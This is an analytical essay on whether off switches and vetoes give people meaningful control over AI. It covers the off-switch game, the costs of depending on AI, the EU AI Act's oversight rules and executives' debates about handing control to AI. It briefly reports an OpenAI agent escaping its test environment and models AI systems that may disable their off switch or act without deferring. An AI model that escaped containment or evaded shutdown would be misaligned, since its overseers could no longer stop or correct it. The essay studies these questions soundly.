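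Engineers have long relied on this reasoning. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) describe the emergency systems that halt a process at a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. These systems are considered useful even though they can't run the process themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses scepticism about simple off switches, but it also says that shutting a model down is often practical and effective when the model runs on known infrastructure.

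### What a veto leaves to somebody else

A veto limits how bad an outcome can be but has little effect on how good it is. Suppose the woman who cannot play has a sister who plays her piano every evening and chooses the music. The woman can close the lid whenever she likes. She values an evening of silence at 0, waltzes at 1 and Chopin at 50. The sister prefers waltzes, so she plays them, and the woman never closes the lid because she would rather hear waltzes than nothing. Although she can stop the music on any evening, she gets only a fiftieth of the value she would get from Chopin.

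She could threaten to keep the piano lid closed until her sister agrees to play some Chopin, but she would lose the waltzes if she carried out the threat, and her sister may not believe her. People who can only stop an AI system are in the same position if it keeps offering them plans that are slightly better than nothing.

It also matters who holds the veto. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers want kill switches without settling who may use one, what it would shut off or when using it would be justified. If only a company's staff can stop its system, those few people have the last word, and everyone else has no more of a veto than before.

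### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the prior question of whether an AI system would have any reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot with a plan can carry it out without asking, tell a person about it and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it is unsure whether she would like the plan.

Suppose the plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. Switching the AI off is worth 0.

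| What happens | Average result for the person |
|---|---|
| The robot acts without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| The robot switches itself off | 0 |
| It defers to a person who can tell which case holds | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| It defers to a person who tosses a coin | 0.5 × (−2) = −1 |

A person who can tell a good plan from a bad one lets the good one through and stops the bad one. Deferring to her beats switching off by 6 and beats acting unchecked by 8. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller margin, 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this incentive is never negative when the person chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good. Option value is never negative for the same reason.

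Deferring to the coin-tosser is worse than switching off, even though she has the same switch. Most people fall between these two. If a person judges the plan correctly with probability *q* in either case, the average is 6*q* − 8(1 − *q*), or 14*q* − 8. This is above 0 only if she is right more than four times in seven, or about 57 per cent of the time. Below that, she would do better to leave the robot off than to judge its plans.

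Both users can stop the robot, so they have equal control of it under the ability account. The difference between 6 and −1 comes entirely from what they know, so the value of the switch depends on how well its user judges when to use it.

People's mistakes may be less random than this formula assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. She approves a plan worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 10, she approves the good plan about 73 per cent of the time and the bad one about 12 per cent of the time, and the average result is about 3.4. This gives some support to relying on a veto, since a person who makes mistakes on small decisions may still recognise a disaster.

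But the robot's incentive to defer also depends on how uncertain it is. If the good case had a 0.8 chance, acting without asking would be worth 4 on average. Deferring to somebody who always knows would be worth 8, but deferring to the coin-tosser would be worth only 2, so a robot that cared about her interests would go ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show "a big red off switch" to a toddler riding alone to preschool. A robot that is completely certain what a person wants gains nothing by deferring to her, and loses something if she might make a mistake.

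*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where a person first communicates her preferences and the robot then estimates them. If she is not fully rational, the robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

A veto would be more useful to a well-informed person if she could see another plan after rejecting one. Suppose she can reject up to two plans, the plans are independent, and delay does no harm. The chance that all three plans are bad is 0.4³, or 0.064, so her average rises from 6 to 9.36. With enough plans to choose from, a veto begins to look like steering. But she can still choose only among the plans she is offered, and the game assumes that the robot is trying to help her. Without that assumption, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot would wait for her answer.

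### When the AI knows something its user doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person can judge the plan as well as the robot can. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that suits one version or the other, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

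| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **She has version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **She has version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the AI always asks first, but she can't see which code it has. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Her overall average is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.

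She does better if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code then brings her 3 or −1. When the AI asks about the newer code, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which brings her 0 or 5, so her overall average is 7/4. Even a perfectly rational person, with an AI whose goals match hers exactly, can therefore do worse by insisting on a veto over everything.

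Either of them can fix this by telling the other what they know. If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations and average (3 + 5)/4, or 2. If she instead told the AI which version she had, it could get the same average without asking her anything. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the person already knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer to her without loss, and that if the AI knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. They also found that giving the person more information can make the AI defer to her less often under the best joint policy.

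This result is a problem for anyone who defends the switch only by its consequences. By that standard, people should keep it only while they know something useful that the AI doesn't. But the model gives the person and the AI identical aims, and nobody can be sure of that outside a model. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an AI allowed to act without asking would misuse that freedom and leave her with −10. Her average would then be 0.9 × 1.75 − 0.1 × 10, or 0.575, compared with 1 if it always asks and the rule holds. She would do better on average by insisting on the veto, even though it leaves her with less when the AI behaves well.

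### What it costs to stop

In both games, stopping is worth 0, as if the person could return to her life as it was before the system arrived. That becomes less true as people come to rely on the system, as the company did after it dismissed its clerks. We can add this to the first game by making stopping worth −*c* instead of 0, where *c* is positive. The person can still tell a good plan from a bad one, and the switch still works perfectly.

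| Cost of stopping | Average with the switch | Average without it | What the switch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 15 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 20 or more | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Once stopping the system means a loss of 20, she gains nothing by stopping even a plan she knows is bad. She has the same power over the system as before, but it no longer affects what happens. The switch would still help if the bad case were worth −1,000, because she would accept a loss of 20 or 30 to avoid it. So dependence on the system first weakens people's veto over ordinary harms. They can still stop a catastrophe, as long as stopping is not itself a catastrophe.

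In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese AI models with downloadable weights. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report warns that removing these models once companies depend on them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

The chairmen based that warning on a precedent, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalls in the report's foreword. In 2012, another House committee warned about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund its removal. Replacing a model on a rented server is presumably easier than replacing equipment on rural masts, so the comparison may exaggerate the difficulty.

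Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's figure of roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day for an Airbnb assistant built on Chinese models. Airbnb could presumably switch the assistant off right away, but if one person could handle ten interactions an hour, it would need 1,000 people working eight-hour days to replace it. Switching to a different model could end its reliance on Chinese AI for this work, but Airbnb would still depend on AI just as much.

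Even a short, voluntary stop can put a developer at a disadvantage. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got out of its test environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI did stop, which counts in favour of the veto. But it now wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, which suggests it doesn't expect every developer to keep accepting that disadvantage alone.

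*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the ability to intervene as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions around a system. It depends on six things:

- whether people can find the source of the trouble;
- whether they can observe what it is doing;
- whether somebody has the authority to act;
- whether they can isolate or interrupt the right components;
- how far important services depend on the system;
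- whether an independent fallback exists.

A physical switch helps mainly with the fourth item on the list. One item can also work against another. For example, running extra copies of a system keeps a service going when one copy fails, but then stopping one copy may not stop the harm.

### A switch and a person who understands it

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires more than an off switch for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state. Yampolskiy's car, which stops at once in the middle of the highway, would not meet the second requirement.

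These two requirements correspond to the two weaknesses of a veto in the off-switch game. A person who understands a system is more likely to be right about when to stop it, and stopping it does less harm if it shuts down into a safe state. But a safe state prevents only part of that harm. A hospital's scheduling software might shut down without losing any records and still leave nobody able to say which patient is due in which operating theatre.

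The obligation does not apply yet. Jordan Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, without changing the duty of human oversight. The deadline for other high-risk systems is August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time. Companies and public bodies will meanwhile keep building these systems into their work, so some of the dependence that makes the systems hard to stop may develop before the law requires a safe way to stop them.

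### What AI leaders argued about in November 2026

In November 2026, several leaders of AI companies publicly debated whether people should hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand over authority and in many cases should. They argue, much as in the off-switch game, that once an AI system is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide may be irrational or even wrong.

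Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei said elsewhere that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he favoured limits on how autonomously it builds its successors. He therefore wants people to keep control of society's goals while AI has a good deal of discretion over the means, much as a passenger chooses the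 destination and leaves the driving to a good chauffeur.

The distinction between performing a task and governing is sound but hard to apply, because many activities fall between braking for a pedestrian, which is a task, and writing a constitution, which is governing. Mills points to a 2024 essay in which Amodei described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei added that the systems' judgements could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is close to the centre of what governments do. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. But Amodei may have described the possibility without recommending it, and he has also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea".

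Amodei's rivals said much the same. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also called a gradual handover of society's future "a terrible idea" and said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Both men were talking about the power to decide society's direction, which Amodei also says people should keep. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei complained that competitors repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, took his side. The complaint is fair to the extent that all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision.

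Altman also linked control to understanding. He told the United Nations Security Council in September that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on November 30 in a proposal for limits on superintelligence. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Control does not require understanding everything, since people can drive cars without knowing anything about engines. But OpenAI's proposal is more modest in practice, since its first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

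Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry expect AI to take over running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that they expect this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. Ball is concerned with how people can keep control of their institutions. Elon Musk seems closer to the view Ball rejects, and has said that people will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives.

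None of these remarks relies on an off switch. Trump treats control as the power to stop a machine, while the executives mostly meant the power to choose where society goes. A person could accept Trump's claim and still share every worry that Altman, Wang and Amodei expressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the companies rejecting a handover have no better plan for a world with superintelligence, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it. If he is right, the executives are not much closer to keeping control just because they agree on which kind matters.

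### Keeping the switch and losing the rest

The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several things that people might lose to AI. He is writing about AI systems that seize power, but his distinctions also help when people hand tasks to AI voluntarily. A country might let AI systems run its hospitals, farms, courts and budget, and keep a switch that reliably turns them all off. If the citizens used it, the hospitals would close and food would run short within a week.

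Bales uses *domination* to mean illegitimate power over people, where power is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. An honourable basketball coach's power over a consenting team is not domination. The switch gives the citizens some protection against domination, because they could respond to an intolerable order by turning everything off. It protects them much less against a long series of unpleasant orders, because no single order would be bad enough to justify closing the hospitals.

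*Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming friendships. While the systems run well, the citizens may have more of this ability than anyone before them. But they would lose much of it if they used the switch, so in threatening to use it they are largely threatening to harm themselves.

The switch does least to prevent *disenfranchisement*, the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales treats this as a matter of degree, and people with a working switch keep some influence because they can still decide whether the arrangement continues. But the systems decide what the courts enforce, what the farms grow and which diseases get research money, and citizens can respond only by stopping everything. Musk's Labrador has a similar power when it lies down and refuses to go any further, though its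 owner still decides where it lives.

Bales thinks that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain enormous power, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. In the imaginary country, people lose control without a seizure of power, through many separate decisions to delegate, each of which may be sensible. The country is still an extreme case, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not regard such dependence as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, people who still know how to do the work and rehearsed transitions would all make stopping less disruptive. For example, a city that lets AI run its water supply could have its engineers run the pumps by hand for one weekend every year. The exercise would take effort, and residents might complain, but the engineers would know whether the city could cope with the system switched off.
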